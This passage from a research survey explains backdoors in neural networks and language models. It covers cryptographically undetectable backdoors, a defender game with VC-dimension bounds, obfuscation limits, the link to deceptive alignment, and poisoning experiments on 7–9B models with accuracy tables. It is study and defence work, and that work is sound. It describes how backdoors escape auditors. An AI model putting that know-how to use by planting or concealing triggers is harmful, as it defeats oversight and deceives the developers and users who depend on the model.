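The second construction also hides the backdoor's existence, but only in a simple network with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed during training. The attacker chooses those weights so that no efficient test can distinguish them from properly random ones, even with the training data and a full description of the model. The proof relies on the difficulty of certain mathematical problems, some of which also underlie quantum-resistant cryptography. Spectral signatures couldn't detect this backdoor, and neither could any other efficient method unless it also solved those problems. Trigger inversion would fail too because, as Khilar points out, recovering a working trigger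 means detecting the backdoor.

The same small change triggers this backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy it, a weakness the signature version lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor a proof of concept, because in most networks training also changes the initially random weights. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues have since extended this kind of result to pretrained image models. Khilar also cites a proof by Bogdanov and colleagues for some deep networks that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

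A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input, which can cancel the effect of a small trigger. An attacker who knows how large the alterations are can use a larger trigger.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Instead of examining a model with no clue about the trigger, the defender receives a model together with one input, and has to say whether that input sets off a backdoor. They describe this as a game:

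1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ from some class of functions, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but can differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

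The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. Two functions might differ on only one input, and if the attacker could choose everything, either could be the original.

A defender with unlimited computing power can label a fairly small random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learn a new function from them, and compare the two functions' answers on the given input. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes a majority vote. If the backdoor affects at most one in a million inputs ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one. Most of the new functions therefore learn only the normal behaviour and give a different answer from the suspect on an input that contains the trigger.

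This works only if the normal behaviour can be learned from a sample of that size. The relevant measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the class of functions can label in every possible combination. The best confidence that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta(d\varepsilon)$ means a quantity that grows in proportion to $d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins. If $d$ is a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 1 and the guarantee may be no better than a coin toss. Large language models have very large VC dimensions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

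A defender with realistic computing power can still win whenever an efficient program can learn the class of functions. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees when inputs are uniformly random. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to each input, and a special case for one rare input requires an unusually long series, so the defender only has to count the tests.

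Christiano and colleagues show that, under one assumption, no efficient defender can detect backdoors in general computer programs of reasonable size noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the trigger. The assumption is that programs can be obfuscated, or scrambled so that nobody can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour.

But the attacker needs a secret key to build the obfuscated program, and a defender who had that key could easily spot the trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) therefore suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when the backdoor appears. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't.

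### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

All these proofs assume the attacker can construct the model directly, or at least choose its random weights. Most backdoors that researchers study come from training on poisoned examples instead. Khilar cites an argument that the cryptographic obstacle therefore doesn't apply to such backdoors, and considers the weights-only results an example of this.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers and trains a model on examples labelled by that rule. The paper argues that if the backdoor works on new inputs, the training program must have learned the rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could then run the same program and learn the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn,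 the attacker can't teach it to the model either.

Kaneko tested this by fine-tuning four open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The table shows how accurately the Qwen2.5-7B models distinguished triggers from other lists. Guessing would score 0.50.

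| Trigger examples | Easy rule: attacker's model | Easy rule: defender's model | Hard rule: attacker's model | Hard rule: defender's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Both rules were secret, but the defender could still learn the easier one. Neither the defender nor the attacker's model could learn the harder one. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's model scored 0.85 on its training lists, so it had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

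Results were similar for three backdoors from earlier research, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The defender's accuracy was always within two percentage points of the attacker's. These backdoors may escape particular detectors, but their rules can still be learned. But a filter based on a learned rule could flag too many ordinary prompts to be practical. For the writing style, the defender was 80% accurate when half the inputs contained the trigger. If its errors were spread evenly between inputs with and without the trigger, it would flag about one in five ordinary prompts.

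The argument assumes that information about the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. This excludes attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training or specially optimise the training inputs. The argument also assumes that the poisoned inputs resemble those on which the attacker will use the backdoor, and that the defender has full access to the model and knows the training method.

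The most demanding assumption is that the defender already has as many labelled examples, including triggers, as the attacker used. An auditor with a suspect model and no poisoned data has no triggers, and the hard part is finding the first one. Kaneko acknowledges this and distinguishes learning the rule from detecting a backdoor or finding a single trigger. The result also concerns recognising triggers, which the suspect model can already do, so a defender who knew the payload could test any input by running the model on it.

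So Kaneko's argument doesn't contradict the signature argument, which is about producing a trigger. If the trigger is a password, one example is enough to learn the rule "contains this password", but a model could in principle store only a scrambled version that nobody can reverse. If the attacker then deleted the training data, an auditor might not be able to recover the password, even though the rule was easy to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't seem to hide triggers this thoroughly, since the models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study often reproduced their triggers word for word.

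Kaneko also tested whether trigger inversion could supply the missing examples. The trigger was a secret set of up to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. The defender knew the payload, and PICCOLO searched the backdoored model for strings that produced it. Kaneko used these strings to create likely triggers and labelled each by whether the model responded with the payload. With one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. In these tests, the main obstacle was getting good examples, which became harder as the trigger grew more complex.

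How much Kaneko's argument helps a defender depends on what the attacker controls. It may apply to an attacker who can influence the model only by slipping examples into a company's training data, but it doesn't apply to one who uploads a finished model, because that attacker can set the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues put cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.
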